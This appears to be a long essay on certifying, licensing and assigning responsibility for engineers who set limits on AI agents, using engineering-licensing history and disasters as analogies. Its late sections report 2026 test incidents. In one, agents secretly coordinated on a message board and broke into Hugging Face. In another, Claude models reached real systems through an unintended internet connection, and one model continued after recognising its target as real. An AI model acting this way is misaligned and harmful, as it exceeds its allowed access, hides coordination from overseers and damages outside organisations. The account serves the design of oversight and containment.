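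Nuclear regulators rely much less on experience. In the United States, the people who operate a reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, partly on a control-room simulator, where examiners can simulate a burst pipe or a failed pump and watch how the candidates respond. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Operators must also requalify throughout that time, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

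The simulator lets an operator who has never had a serious accident show what she would do in one. It is expensive because somebody has to build a copy of a control room and model the physics behind it. A board for constraint engineers could run simulated tests far more cheaply. The refund agent is software, so a copy connected to a mock payment service behaves almost exactly like the original, although the customers' emails are harder to copy realistically.

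### A practical test on a live agent

The board could give each candidate a working copy of the refund agent, a page describing what the owner wants, and four hours. It would plant faults in the harness beforehand, such as a limit that applies only to single refunds, a tool that accepts any account, and a restart that can repeat a payment. The candidate would have to write a specification, find the faults and repair them. Halfway through, the payment company would add an optional field to its tool. In the last hour, pretend money would start going to a stranger, and the candidate would have to stop the agent, preserve the records and identify the fraudulent payments.

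A program could do much of the marking. After the test, it would send each candidate's harness a hidden set of requests and check the payment records. The set must include proper requests, because a candidate could otherwise prevent every fraud by blocking all refunds. The board might use 100 improper requests and 200 proper ones, and require that no improper requests are paid and at least 190 proper ones are.

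Using a live model makes the examination less fair, because the model's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose it falls for a certain hostile email in 5% of runs, and every candidate tries that email 20 times. About 36% of candidates will never see it fail (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong. ISO's draft requires examinations to give comparable results, in difficulty as well as content. The board could record a set of the model's requests, good and bad, and replay the same set to every candidate's harness. Replays can't show whether a candidate's written instructions improved the model's behaviour, so the board would have to judge the instructions over many live runs.

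A test with more faults can also separate competent engineers from weak ones more reliably. Suppose a competent engineer can deal with 80% of the faults the board might plant, and a weak one with 50%. A test with five faults and a pass mark of four will pass about 74% of competent candidates and 19% of weak ones. A test with 20 smaller faults and a pass mark of 14 will pass about 91% and 6%. It would therefore be better to split the four hours into many short problems than to build one elaborate problem, although the incident probably has to stay whole.

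Candidates would also want to use a coding agent, as they do at work. The draft requires certifying bodies to keep out "unauthorized aids", which leaves a board free to authorise some. If the board allowed an agent, an excellent score might mostly reflect the tool's work. The board could therefore plant errors in the agent's suggestions, as Alenezi proposes for students, and add a 20-minute interview. In the interview, an examiner might say that two customers share a card and ask which limits would now be wrong. Examiners differ in strictness, so the board would need to have two of them mark some of the same interviews, then compare their marks.

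### Renewal and withdrawal

Under ISO's draft, certifying bodies have to justify how often people must renew their certification. They have to consider how fast the technology changes, how mature the field is and what harm an incompetent person could do. For constraint engineers, all three factors favour frequent renewal.

Most existing schemes renew certificates through continuing education. Under IAPP's *CPE Policy*, holders who earn enough credits don't have to retest. Credits are cheap to administer and encourage people to keep reading, but ten hours of webinars wouldn't show that an engineer had noticed a new field in a payment tool. A better arrangement might be a full practical test every three years and an hour's exercise each year on a harness with a recent kind of fault. Reactor operators requalify in roughly this way. The draft also lets a body ask for more between renewals. If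 the scheme's requirements change, the body must publish how existing holders will show that they meet the new ones.

A certificate is also worth more if the body can withdraw it. The draft requires the body to set criteria for suspension and withdrawal, and to have an enforceable agreement that people will stop advertising a certificate they have lost. Employers can ask whether a certificate is still valid. In practice, the easiest grounds to act on are administrative. The IAPP suspends people who miss their education credits or fees, and ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* warns that anyone who cheats in the examination may have their certificate revoked. Withdrawing a certificate over a badly designed refund limit is much harder, because somebody first has to investigate the engineer's work.

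### Whether certified people do better work

The AI credentials are too new to have much of a track record, so the evidence comes from older occupations, and it is mixed. *Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes* (2002), by Lisa Sharp and colleagues, reviewed studies of whether patients did better under doctors certified in a specialty. Of 33 findings, 16 showed better outcomes under certified doctors, 14 showed no difference and three showed worse outcomes. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (2008), by Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger, found that a teacher's certification status made little difference on average to pupils' test results in New York City schools. Teachers with the same status differed greatly in effectiveness.

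Even the favourable findings don't show that certification improves work, because conscientious doctors may be more likely to seek a certificate. This limitation matters more to a government deciding whether to pay for the scheme than to an employer, who only wants to know whom to hire.

Examinations that resemble the work have done better. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a practical examination with actors as patients. Those who scored poorly on communication with the actors later drew more complaints from real patients. One study of doctors can't settle the matter for engineers, but it is a reason to fund the practical test before adding more multiple-choice questions.

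### When AI can supply the answers

A current language model could probably pass most of the written papers in the table, so candidates could use one to cheat. If this raised the pass rate of incompetent candidates from 20% to 60%, the share of certificate holders who are competent would fall from 82% to 60%. Issuers know about the risk. The IAPP's remote examinations forbid extra monitors, other programs and even talking to oneself, and ISACA makes candidates in India, mainland China and Hong Kong take AAISM at a test centre.

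A deeper problem would remain even if nobody cheated. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that professional credentials certify human judgement on the assumption that it is scarce, and that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost. A bridge still needs a licensed engineer's signature, but software may have supplied much of the judgement behind the design, in which case it is unclear what the licence certifies. Customers also still pay prices that reflect the shortage of licensed people, even though the work has become cheap.

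Lovén's article is an opinion piece with no data on any examination. Its argument depends heavily on the term "competent-looking", but a persuasive hazard analysis can still be wrong. Lovén accepts that checked and tested claims become more valuable as plausible ones become easier to produce, which if anything favours constraint engineers, because checking is most of their job. The argument is a much stronger objection to examinations that ask people to recall or recognise good answers. A certificate for constraint engineers would have to show that the holder can tell when a convincing answer is wrong.

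Lovén suggests some replacements, including narrower credentials for specific ways of working with AI, and points to aviation, where pilots need a type rating for certain aircraft as well as a general certificate. Constraint engineers could likewise hold a general certificate and a rating for each harness they work on. A rating would lapse after a major change to its harness. The shop's owner could learn from a rating whether the engineer knows the software the shop runs, which the general certificate can't show. But an engineer who works with four harnesses would need four ratings. The vendor's staff would also be best able to write each examination, so one interest could still dominate the scheme.

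## Choosing between voluntary certification, a protected title and a licence

A law against hiring unqualified engineers would have little effect at the shop unless someone noticed when the owner broke it. Certification, a protected title and a licence differ in what they forbid, whom they apply to and who enforces them.

| Option | What it forbids | Whom it reaches | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
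| Certification | Claiming a certificate one doesn't hold | People who apply for it | The certifying body, and employers who insist on the certificate |
| Protected title | Using the title without qualifying for it | Anyone who uses the title | A regulator, through fines and the courts |
| Licence | Doing the reserved work | Everyone who does the work, unless the law exempts them | A regulator, and officials who refuse unlicensed work |

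Officials do much of the work of enforcing licences in civil engineering. An American city won't normally approve plans for a large building until a licensed engineer has sealed them, so an unlicensed designer gets caught before construction starts. No city reviews the limits set on an AI agent that issues refunds, so a regulator probably wouldn't learn that an unlicensed person had set them until money went missing.

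### How American engineers came to need licences

Clarence Johnston became Wyoming's state engineer in 1903. People who wanted water for irrigation had to send maps of streams, canals and reservoirs to his office, and many came from people with no training. According to *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, the errors made it hard for his staff to supervise the state's water. Johnston helped draft a bill, and in 1907 Wyoming became the first state to require registration of anyone who publicly claimed to be an engineer or land surveyor, a rule closer to a protected title than to a licence.

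The evidence that the law worked is slight. ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* quotes Johnston's report of a change "in the character of maps and plans" after it passed. Johnston was praising his own law, but he also ran the office that received the maps. Other states followed, with Montana the last in 1947.

In March 1937 a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 students and teachers. In response, the state legislature created a licensing board for engineers that year. The history published by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors says the law also reserved the title "engineer" for people with a licence. Texas also began to require a strong smell in natural gas so that people would notice leaks. If there has been no similar school explosion since, that requirement probably contributed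 more than licensing did.

The Texas licence was also easier to get than one might expect. Until 1992 the board judged candidates on education and experience and didn't require an examination.

### The industrial exemption

American companies began campaigning around 1940 for laws that would let their own engineers work without licences, according to Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*. Texas exempted employees of private industry in 1965. The same legislature made it easier for the licensing board to get an injunction against unlicensed practice, but the law now covered far fewer people.

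NSPE counts 53 states and territories that allow some exemption from licensing. About 28% of American engineers have a licence. Those who need one mostly sell their services directly to the public or approve designs that a state agency has to see.

There is a reasonable case for exempting industry's engineers from licensing. Someone who buys a car deals with the manufacturer, which tests the brakes and pays if they fail, so licensing each of its engineers might add cost without adding much safety. NSPE also reports the view that the exemption was a political compromise that eased resistance to licensing. The society wants states to phase the exemptions out, and holds that every engineer in charge of work that could endanger the public should need a licence (NSPE 2014).

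A gas accident in Massachusetts strongly supports the case for licensing. In September 2018, a utility north of Boston was replacing an old cast-iron gas main while the pressure-sensing lines were still attached to it. When the pressure in the old main fell, the equipment pushed more gas into the live system, causing fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. The utility's engineers had left the sensing lines out of the work plan, and Massachusetts didn't require a licensed engineer to review the plan.

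The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, recommended that every state require such a review. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports that 31 states exempted gas projects from it. Massachusetts soon ended its exemption for utilities. Boykin, writing for NSPE, says the society wanted other states to do the same.

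A constraint engineer would recognise the mistake. The controls worked, but they were measuring pressure in the wrong pipe. A daily refund limit fails in the same way if it adds up payments under a customer number that the model supplied. A licensed reviewer might catch either mistake, though a licence doesn't guarantee it.

If a state licensed constraint engineers and kept the usual exemption, the shop's own developer and the vendor's staff wouldn't need a licence. The engineer whom the humanitarian agency employs to maintain its intake agent probably wouldn't either. A freelancer who sets up refund agents for three small shops would need one, so the law would mostly apply to people who work on the less dangerous agents.

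Governments can require a licensed engineer for specific decisions instead of licensing a whole occupation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the National Society of Professional Engineers reports, federal regulators issued a rule that requires a licensed engineer to review and certify certain changes to a well's casing and cement.

### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a field it could license. No examination in the subject existed, so the board licensed people on experience. Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a software company's blog post, lists the requirements as nine references and either 16 years of engineering experience, 12 years with an accredited degree or six with a doctorate. By May 2002 the board's register showed 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software.

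The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) decided in May 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers. Its advisory panel had asked the Texas board why it wanted to license them, and the board replied that it wanted to assure public safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the ACM's position, says nobody knew how to write a test that would do that, because programs have nothing like building codes. It also points out that the scheme would cover consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems.

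The ACM then set up a task force under two specialists in software safety, John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Its members included a lawyer, an ethicist and a vice-president of a company that made medical implants. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports the task force's unanimous conclusion that licensing people who write safety-critical software as professional engineers would be neither practical nor effective.

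Several of their reasons were about the examinations. Candidates would first have to pass an eight-hour examination in engineering fundamentals, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most programmers had never studied. Boards had switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates went to court over subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test skill in safety-critical software. A typical examination changed every three years, which was too slow for computing. Licences also usually gave only the title "Professional Engineer", so a civil engineer could legally decide that she was competent to approve the software in a pacemaker, although the state could discipline her if she was wrong.

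Knight and Leveson also asked who would need the licence. Designers, testers and project managers all affect whether software is safe, and someone who configures a commercial product might too. Instead of licensing, they wanted a mixture of regulation, standards, better education, pressure from insurers and independent inspection.

David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, supported licensing. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), he argues that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in many products, so the reasons for licensing other engineers also applied to the people who wrote software. Knight and Leveson would almost certainly have agreed that software could kill people, but they objected that an American licence wouldn't cover most of the people who wrote it.

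The early results in Texas supported the opponents of licensing. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), by two professors who had opposed the scheme, found that it had practically no effect, good or bad, in its first four years. No student had asked them about a licence, and they thought companies could tell a professional from a charlatan without one. Their evidence was informal, drawn from their current and former students, but the later numbers agree with it.

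### The national examination

In 2006 Texas began requiring every applicant to pass an exam, which shut out software engineers who didn't want to sit one in another field. Supporters of licensing, including NSPE, the IEEE and the Texas board, asked the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the national exams, to create one for software. Ten state boards sent letters of support, and NCEES cited a survey in which two-thirds of software engineers in industry were in favour.

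*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes the job analysis behind the specification. The survey reached 4,386 working email addresses and 323 people completed it, a response rate of 7.4%. On average, respondents wanted to give safety, security and privacy just under 10% of the exam, and the committee raised this to 14%. A board for constraint engineers would need to make a similar correction for incidents. Laplante and colleagues expected nine more states to join Texas in 2013 in requiring licences for some software engineers, and the rest to follow eventually.

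NSPE announced that the software engineering PE exam would give "thousands of software engineers" a path to a licence. Twelve people took it in April 2013 and six passed. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 in chemical engineering and 37 in agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). After five sittings, the total was 81 candidates. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it discontinued this one after April 2019.

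The industrial exemption explains only part of this, because most chemical engineers work in industry too. The United States had roughly 30,000 chemical engineers at the time and more than a million software developers. About one in 100 chemical engineers sat the examination for the first time that year, compared with fewer than one in 60,000 software developers.

Tim Miller, who ran the council's examinations, gave NSPE two explanations. He said few people with software engineering degrees were taking the fundamentals exam, which students usually take near the end of their degrees, and that if state boards didn't regulate software engineers, "it's tough to get people to take the exam." An exempt employee had little to gain from a licence, and Knight and Leveson had warned that having one could expose her to malpractice suits, insurance against which cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions.

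### Would constraint engineers have the same problems?

Some of these problems were specific to the scheme. A board for constraint engineers would not need to test candidates on thermodynamics. It could also use a practical test graded by a program that checks payment records, because candidates would have less to dispute in court than with an examiner's opinion of an essay. The industrial exemption would be harder to avoid, since the companies that wanted it for their engineers would want it for these engineers too.

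Lack of demand from employers might be the biggest problem. A licensed constraint engineer would have a duty to object when a manager wanted fewer approvals, and few managers will pay extra for that. Respondents to the survey before the software examination could say they were in favour without committing to anything, so similar support here would be weak evidence of demand. Better questions would be whether employers would turn down an uncertified candidate and whether engineers would pay for the examination themselves.

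Demand for a certification can exist without a licence, as it does in cybersecurity. Many people hold ISACA's voluntary CISM partly because the US Department of Defense has long required it or another approved certificate for many security jobs, for both staff and contractors. A large customer created demand that state licensing boards never created for software engineers. Insurers or governments that buy agents could do the same for constraint engineers by asking who set the limits and what examination that person had passed.

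### Who may be called an engineer

In practice, regulators have spent much of their effort on protected titles arguing about the word "engineer", although such a title looks like a compromise between voluntary certification and a licence. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the Texas Occupations Code, defines an engineer as a person with a licence. Two professors at Rice responded by renaming their course "software construction".

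Canada's engineering bodies have gone to court over the use of "engineer" and "engineering" in software. Two of them sued Memorial University of Newfoundland in the 1990s because it taught a programme called software engineering outside its engineering faculty. In Alberta, the engineering regulator took a software company called Jobber to court because its staff used titles such as "software engineer". A judge ruled in 2023 that people could use the title as long as they didn't imply that the regulator had licensed them. Later that year, the province changed its law to allow people to use the title.

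Oregon's regulator fared worse. Mats Järlström, who had studied electrical engineering in Sweden, wrote to officials that yellow lights were too short for turning drivers. He called himself an engineer, and the state board fined him $500. He sued, and in 2018 a federal judge found that the law restricting the title violated his right to free speech.

These regulators were trying to control a word that many people already used. "Constraint engineer" would be easier to protect because hardly anyone uses it, but for the same reason customers wouldn't look for it. An employer could also avoid the law by advertising for an "agent operations lead". Protecting the title would make sense once customers relied on it and unqualified people used it to win work.

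In Britain, anyone may use the title "engineer", but the Engineering Council, which operates under a royal charter, decides who may be called a "Chartered Engineer". Joining its register is voluntary, and members who break its rules can lose their place. By contrast, anyone who fits gas boilers for a living must be on the Gas Safe Register or work for a business that is, although the person who designs a boiler's control system may not need to be registered.

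### Fire engineers after Grenfell

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people after spreading up combustible cladding that builders had fitted during a refurbishment. Fire engineers advise on how a building will behave in a fire and how people will get out, and in Britain anyone could call themselves a fire engineer. The consultants who advised on the refurbishment had written in a draft that the work would not make fire spread worse on the outside of the building. They said a later version would confirm this with an analysis, but they never produced one.

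In September 2024 the public inquiry recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession of fire engineer, and that an independent body set standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. It also recommended that experts write an authoritative statement of what a competent fire engineer should know. The government accepted these recommendations in February 2025.

Even after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people, the regulator first needed someone to write down the fire engineering profession's knowledge. Constraint engineers would need that too, but they have less to build on. Britain already had university courses in fire engineering and a professional institution that registered fire engineers voluntarily. It also had a natural point at which to enforce a new rule, because a tall residential building in England needs a regulator's approval before construction starts.

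A protected title alone might not have prevented the mistake at Grenfell, because a registered fire engineer could also have left a draft unfinished. Registration would have made it possible to discipline the engineer, but somebody else would still have had to refuse to let the work proceed without the analysis.

### What licensing costs

Economists can compare licensed and unlicensed workers because American states license different occupations. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas used this comparison in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) to estimate that licensing an occupation raises wages by about 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. Customers pay more but also value licensed workers more, which offsets about 80% of the higher prices. They put the net loss at about 12% of the value that workers and customers together get from the occupation.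 Workers bore most of this loss because they had to spend time and money qualifying.

The estimate applies only partly here. It comes from occupations that some states license and others don't, so it provides little evidence about doctors, whom every state licenses. It also measures benefits by what customers will pay, so it would leave out harm to the family on the humanitarian agency's list, who aren't customers.

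The fall in employment matters most for safety. Suppose 100 shops would hire an unlicensed constraint engineer, and each shop's agents would cause two serious failures a year. If licensing led 29 of the shops to use the vendor's defaults instead, with five failures a year each, those 29 would have 145 failures. To keep the total at 200, the other 71 shops would have to average less than 0.8 failures, so their licensed engineers would have to prevent more than 60% of the failures that unlicensed ones allow. The failure rates are invented, but a government should make this calculation with real ones before it creates a licence.

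Licensing has saved lives in at least one occupation. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940. They found that maternal mortality fell by about 7% where midwives needed a licence. Infection was a major cause of death in childbirth, and doctors already knew that clean hands reduced it, so a board could teach and enforce a simple rule that worked. Constraint engineers have a few rules like that, such as never letting an agent change its own limits, but most of their work is less settled.

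The results for home repairs were less favourable. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. When the site began to show that a tradesperson's licence had been verified, customers hardly reacted, though they did respond to prices and reviews. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

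Reviews work well for painters because customers can judge the finished work by looking at it, but a constraint engineer's mistakes may stay hidden for months. Reviews would therefore work badly for these engineers, so the study is weak evidence that licensing them would be useless. It is better evidence that buyers may ignore a credential even when a website shows it to them.

There is much less research on engineers. The existing studies suggest that stricter state licensing rules have had little effect on engineers' pay, which isn't surprising since about seven in ten have no licence.

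### The charge of protectionism

A profession that controls entry can keep out competitors as well as incompetent engineers, and engineers have had both motives. NSPE's founder, the bridge builder David Steinman, promoted licensing as the best way for engineers to raise their public standing. The ACM article warned that bodies that depend on engineers' fees would see programmers as "a good growth area". The state can also profit from licensing. From 1991 to 2015, Texas added $200 a year to engineers' fees and put the money into its general budget.

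The history isn't all self-interest, though. Kanazawa, in *Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras*, studied American court rulings on early licensing laws. Courts were more likely to uphold a law when customers found it hard to judge the quality of that occupation's work. This suggests courts allowed more of the laws that could help customers, though a court's approval doesn't show that any of them did.

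For constraint engineers, the most likely abuse is that a large vendor dominates the board and writes rules to suit its own products. Separate ratings for each harness would encourage this.

As one safeguard, Texas added three members of the public to its engineering board in 1981. They take part in everything except reviewing licence applications, which is where the board decides whom to keep out. A board for constraint engineers should give its lay members a vote on entry rules and pass marks, even if engineers do the marking. Sharma would go further and give outsiders half the seats.

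Texas also holds "sunset" reviews of its boards, in which a board closes unless the legislature renews it. These reviews can add rules as well as remove them. The engineering board's review before 2003 led to compulsory continuing education, and the next one led to stronger powers against unlicensed practice. Some states also hold a "sunrise" review before they license an occupation, in which supporters have to show that the public is being harmed and that a milder measure wouldn't work. Supporters of licensing constraint engineers would struggle to show this today, because nobody has counted the harm.

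Courts provide another check on licensing boards. After dentists on North Carolina's dental board ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that competition law applies to a board controlled by active members of the occupation unless the state actively supervises it. A private certifying body has no such exemption, and engineers can ignore it or set up a rival.

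### Conditions that favour each option

Certification suits the refund agent because the shop bears most of the losses and can change its engineer, and because a certificate can adapt to new models faster than a statute can. But it will fail as the software examination did unless buyers ask for it. Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, suggests that software engineers set up voluntary accreditation, perhaps through the ACM, and promote it for senior jobs. He thinks this could have a lot of influence without enforcement. The Texas experience suggests that promotion alone won't be enough, and that a few large employers or insurers would have to commit to the certificate before anyone wrote the exam questions.

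A protected title is useful when clients choose engineers by their title and can't easily check their qualifications. That may happen first among freelancers, who sell to small firms with no technical staff. A protected title would do little inside a large company, where the employer decides what to call its engineers and knows their work. It would be easier to follow Britain and protect a phrase such as "chartered constraint engineer" than to restrict the word "engineer".

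A licence needs much more justification. The work must be able to cause serious, hard-to-reverse harm to people who didn't choose the engineer. Practitioners must agree on a minimum standard that prevents enough harm to outweigh the loss of workers. The law must cover employees, and someone must be able to stop unlicensed work before it does damage. Responding to Sharma's proposal in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of licensing but isn't sure it is feasible.

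A licence is more feasible where a regulator's approval is already required. Warden would therefore start with health and transport, which already have strong rules. A medical regulator could refuse to approve a hospital's medication agent until a licensed engineer had certified its dose limits. The licence would then cover one decision about one class of agents, much like the certification of changes to an oil well, and the hospital's other programmers could work as before.

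The humanitarian agency's intake agent meets the first condition better than almost any other agent, because a wrong decision can leave a family without food, but it fails the last. The agency may write the agent's rules in one country, run them on servers in another and decide cases in a dozen more, and none of those governments necessarily approves the agent before it starts work. Until one of them does, the agency's donors are probably best placed to insist on a qualified engineer, since they can make their funding depend on it.

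## Assigning responsibility for an agent's constraints

A donor who insists on a qualified engineer will also want to know what she is responsible for. Civil engineers settle this through responsible charge, under which a named engineer directly controls the engineering work and answers for it. She marks the plans with her seal, a stamp with her name and licence number, so that the licensing board knows whose licence is at stake if the plans turn out to be dangerous.

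Assigning responsibility is harder when several companies share the work. The refund agent depends on a model developer, a software vendor, a payment company and the shop. In the best-known American case about an engineer's seal, two firms each thought the other had designed the part that failed.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

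In the original design, steel rods hung from the roof and ran through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one below, so that the rods supported each walkway separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from it. Suppose two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's legs. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. In the same way, the change doubled the load on the fourth-floor walkway's connections.

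Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. He told a technician who asked about it that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept", and he assured the architect that it was safe. Federal investigators later found that the original connections had 60% of the strength that the building code required, and the new ones 31%.

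Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings looked finished, so Havens made what they showed, assuming that Duncan had designed the connections.

G.C.E. had another chance to find the mistake. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm extra to check the whole atrium. Jack Gillum, its president, promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the steel in the roof.

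### Who answered for the collapse

Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any plan was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and Gillum hadn't done so. The state board revoked his licence, Duncan's licence and the firm's certificate. In 1988 the appeal court upheld all three revocations, though it struck out one finding against Gillum because the board's complaint hadn't included the charge. The court described the engineer's duty as "non-delegable", meaning he may hand the work to others but is still responsible for it.

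Gillum had argued that he couldn't accept responsibility for Havens's drawings because he had no authority over the people who made them. That is reasonable as a general principle, but his firm had the right to review the drawings, and it approved them when he could have rejected them. The court relied mainly on the wording of the statute, but I doubt its ruling would seem fair if Gillum had lacked the power to reject the drawings.

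Havens, the fabricator, had engineers too, but Missouri exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so they had no licences to lose. The usual industrial exemption could leave a constraint engineer in Gillum's position. For example, a licensed freelancer who connected a vendor's refund tool to a shop's payments might have to answer for a spare account field that the vendor's exempt engineers had left in the tool.

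### The warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations' systems during testing. The companies' accounts can serve as case reports on who set the agents' limits, who checked those limits and who could have stopped the tests.

The largest incident was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

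OpenAI set the limits itself. It built the test environment and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its own staff also did the checking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the run didn't have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical account of the incident.

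On 5 July responders found a more serious problem and took the affected service offline. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

OpenAI's staff had the means to stop the tests, since they did so later in July. But the people who had seen the signs in May weren't the ones making the decisions in July. Blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would probably be unfair. A named engineer in responsible charge of the tests might have helped, mainly because the team in May would have known whom to tell. Her signing a form on 7 July would have helped very little if she hadn't heard from that team.

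OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end a run. Staff who receive the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. These rules make stopping the default unless someone can justify continuing. In June, the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it.

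The choice of tasks was also a constraint, although nobody seems to have treated it as one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The refund agent hands over to a person after ten steps without a result. A similar rule might have ended many of these attempts early, but it would also have made the test a worse measure of what a persistent model can do.

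Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI is still the only source for who decided what, because METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response.

### A connection that nobody checked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. The tests ran in, or involved, an environment belonging to Irregular, a start-up that tests models for AI companies.

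Two companies set the limits in this case. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular provided did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. The misunderstanding resembles the one between G.C.E. and Havens, because each company relied on an arrangement that the other hadn't made.

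Either company could have found the problem by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic also lists live monitoring and a more thorough review of transcripts as measures that might have helped. Occasional spot checks wouldn't have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad. A reviewer who read 500 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one.

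Anthropic could stop the tests, and it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. One of the three models also stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, but an older one continued after doing the same. A model's own judgement is therefore a poor substitute for a person who can stop the test.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Gillum took nearly the opposite position about Havens's drawings. Anthropic's attitude is good for preventing another incident, because it gives the company a reason to check its supplier's work. But it doesn't settle who should pay the organisations that Claude broke into.

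Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain and that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that internet access was unintentionally available. The company's later review blamed "human oversight", according to Johnson's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026). The phrase presumably means a mistake rather than supervision, but it does not identify who made the mistake.

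One supplier's mistake affected three customers, any of which could have tested the connection for itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) briefly describes a different kind of incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, but the testers had deliberately given it access and could explain that decision.

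EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) advises companies that buy AI models to ask how contracts with testers divide responsibility and liability. They should also ask about indemnification, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Besides settling who pays, a contract should name the person on each side who confirms that the connection is closed.

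### Dividing responsibility for the refund agent

Liu separates the harness from the environment in which the agent acts, such as files and databases, and from the platform through which a company supplies the agent. This helps to locate a fault, but responsibility also depends on who could have prevented it. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Party | What it should answer for | What it can stop |
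|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Accurate claims about the model, and notice before changing or retiring it | Access to the model |
| Harness builder | Code that enforces the limits as specified, and a stop control that works | A faulty release, and the agent itself if the builder hosts it |
| Deploying company | The limits, the number of staff, the time allowed for testing and the decision to launch | The whole agent, at any time |
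| Tester | Running the agreed tests, reporting every result and listing what she didn't test | The launch, but only if the company gives her that power |
| Approving employee | Reading each request and following the refund policy | The payment on the screen, and the agent if staff have a stop control |

The constraint engineer may work for the harness builder or the shop. If she works for the shop, she is responsible to it for the specification, but the shop is responsible to everyone else for the agent.

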